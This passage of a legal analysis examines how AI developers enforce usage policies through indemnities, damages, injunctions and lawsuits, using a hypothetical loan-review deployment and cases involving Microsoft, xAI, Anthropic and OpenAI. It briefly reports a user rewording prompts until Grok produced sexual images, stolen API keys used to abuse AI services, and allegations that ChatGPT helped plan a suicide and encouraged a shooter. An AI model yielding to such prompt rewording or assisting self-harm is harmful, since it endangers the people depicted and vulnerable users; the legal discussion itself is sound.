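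The third row reflects an exception in Anthropic's terms, under which the firm owes nothing to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, wilful misconduct or breach of the contract. The firm would argue that the applicants could not have won against Anthropic unless Anthropic had broken the law, so the exception covers all $3 million. Anthropic would reply that this would make the indemnity almost worthless, since courts rarely order a company to pay damages unless it has done something unlawful. The sensible reading is to split the award, with Anthropic paying for its own wrongdoing and the firm paying for the lender's. If the court found that half of the award was for a bias that Anthropic had unlawfully left in the model, the firm would owe $1.5 million.

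The firm may have to pay even if the clerk reviewed every file properly, because its duty also covers claims related to Inputs. Inputs are whatever the firm or its Users submit to Claude, which includes the borrowers' applications. If the firm wins the argument about what "meaningfully" means, or about which version of the policy applied, it might therefore keep its access but still have to pay.

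OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is at least as hard on the firm. The customer must cover any third-party claim related to its application, even if nobody broke a policy. The indemnity clause contains no exception for OpenAI's own violations of law, although a court might hesitate to make a customer pay for those without clearer wording. The liability cap doesn't limit this duty either.

An indemnity is worth only what the firm can pay. If the firm had $800,000, including the money from the lender, Anthropic would have to pay the other $2.2 million itself. It might then try to recover some of that from the lender. Many legal systems let a defendant who has paid for harm recover a share from someone else liable for the same harm. This is called contribution. The claim doesn't depend on a contract, so Anthropic could bring it even if the lender never agreed to the policy. It does depend on the law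 under which the applicants sued, and some statutes don't allow it.

The firm should deal with this gap before it signs the lender. The simplest solution is a higher liability cap for breaches of the usage policy than for everything else, since few lenders would agree to no cap.

### Damages and injunctions

Anthropic would gain very little if it sued the firm for its own losses. It has received its fees, and careless reviews at a lender don't damage its servers. It might argue that the publicity had driven customers away, but its terms exclude damages for lost business and goodwill. Henderson and Lemley expect a similar difficulty when customers misuse a model's output, because the developer's loss is hard to measure.

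OpenAI's May 2025 agreement rules out claims for indirect losses, including lost profits, except when a customer breaks the use restrictions. OpenAI could therefore claim lost profits from that customer, if it could prove them, up to the usual cap of a year's fees.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and disobeying one risks punishment for contempt of court. Anthropic's terms let either side seek one without going to arbitration. Courts generally grant injunctions only when money would not be an adequate remedy, so the difficulty of measuring Anthropic's loss would help its case. But a judge would want to know why Anthropic hadn't simply suspended the firm.

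Injunctions are more useful when suspension doesn't work, as with downloaded weights or a user who keeps opening new accounts. Anthropic would struggle to get one against the lender, which has promised it nothing, unless it could prove a tort such as inducing the firm to break its contract.

### The lawsuits so far

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. One large case about misuse of AI models had begun, but it didn't depend on a contract.

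In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group had taken customers' exposed login details, used them to get into AI services including Azure OpenAI, and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft named four defendants in February 2025, and no final judgment appears to have followed.

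Microsoft said the images broke its terms of use, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) does not list breach of contract among its claims. It relies mainly on federal statutes about hacking, copyright protection systems, trademarks and organised crime. It also alleges trespass to computers and interference with contracts.

The hacking claim would be much weaker against a deployer like the lender. Henderson and Lemley explain that since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), someone with lawful access to a computer system doesn't break the federal hacking statute just by using the system in a forbidden way. The lender pays for the tool it uses, whereas the defendants Microsoft sued had allegedly broken in with stolen keys.

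The case is a better warning to the software firm as a possible victim. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account. If thieves copied the firm's API key and used it to make forbidden content, the firm could lose access before it knew anything was wrong.

xAI's case does rest on a contract. It alleges that Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his prompts until Grok turned ordinary photographs into sexual images, some of them of children. It wants damages and an order permanently barring him from the platform. Harwood also faces criminal charges, and had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when The Next Web reported on it.

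xAI relies heavily on an indemnity, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. It wants Harwood to cover its legal costs if the people in the photographs sue it. The software firm faces the same kind of claim, but with a better chance that someone will actually try to collect, since a company is more likely than an individual to have money. Harwood is otherwise a poor guide to the lender's position, because he allegedly opened the accounts himself and so dealt directly with xAI.

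Another xAI suit concerned its terms but not its usage rules. The Verge reported that after Ashley St. Clair sued the company over material Grok had generated, xAI sued her in Texas for filing in a different court from the one its terms required.

Even a developer with a strong complaint may not sue. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of using the results to improve their own models (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). No lawsuit seems to have followed.

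None of these cases is against a business that got a model through an intermediary and broke a rule like the one on loan reviews.

### A user's breach as the developer's defence

A developer can also rely on its usage policy when someone sues it. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT, among other things. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI cited its terms, which require users to follow usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI also relied on its limit on liability.

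The family's lawyer objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI's answer is only one side's argument, but a deployer that sues a developer over a faulty model should expect the same argument in reply.

The developer would still have to prove that the other side agreed to its terms. In a case against xAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the company had produced no screenshots of its sign-up screens and had not specified which screens each plaintiff saw. According to KQED, one plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions.

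People who have never used the model have not agreed to its terms. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The lender's rejected applicants have not agreed to any terms either, so a limit on liability in Anthropic's contract with the firm would not bind them.

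Anthropic could still offer its usage policy as evidence, arguing that it had forbidden unreviewed loan denials and that the lender was therefore to blame. The applicants could use the same policy against Anthropic, because its entry on credit makes it hard for Anthropic to claim it never foresaw the harm.
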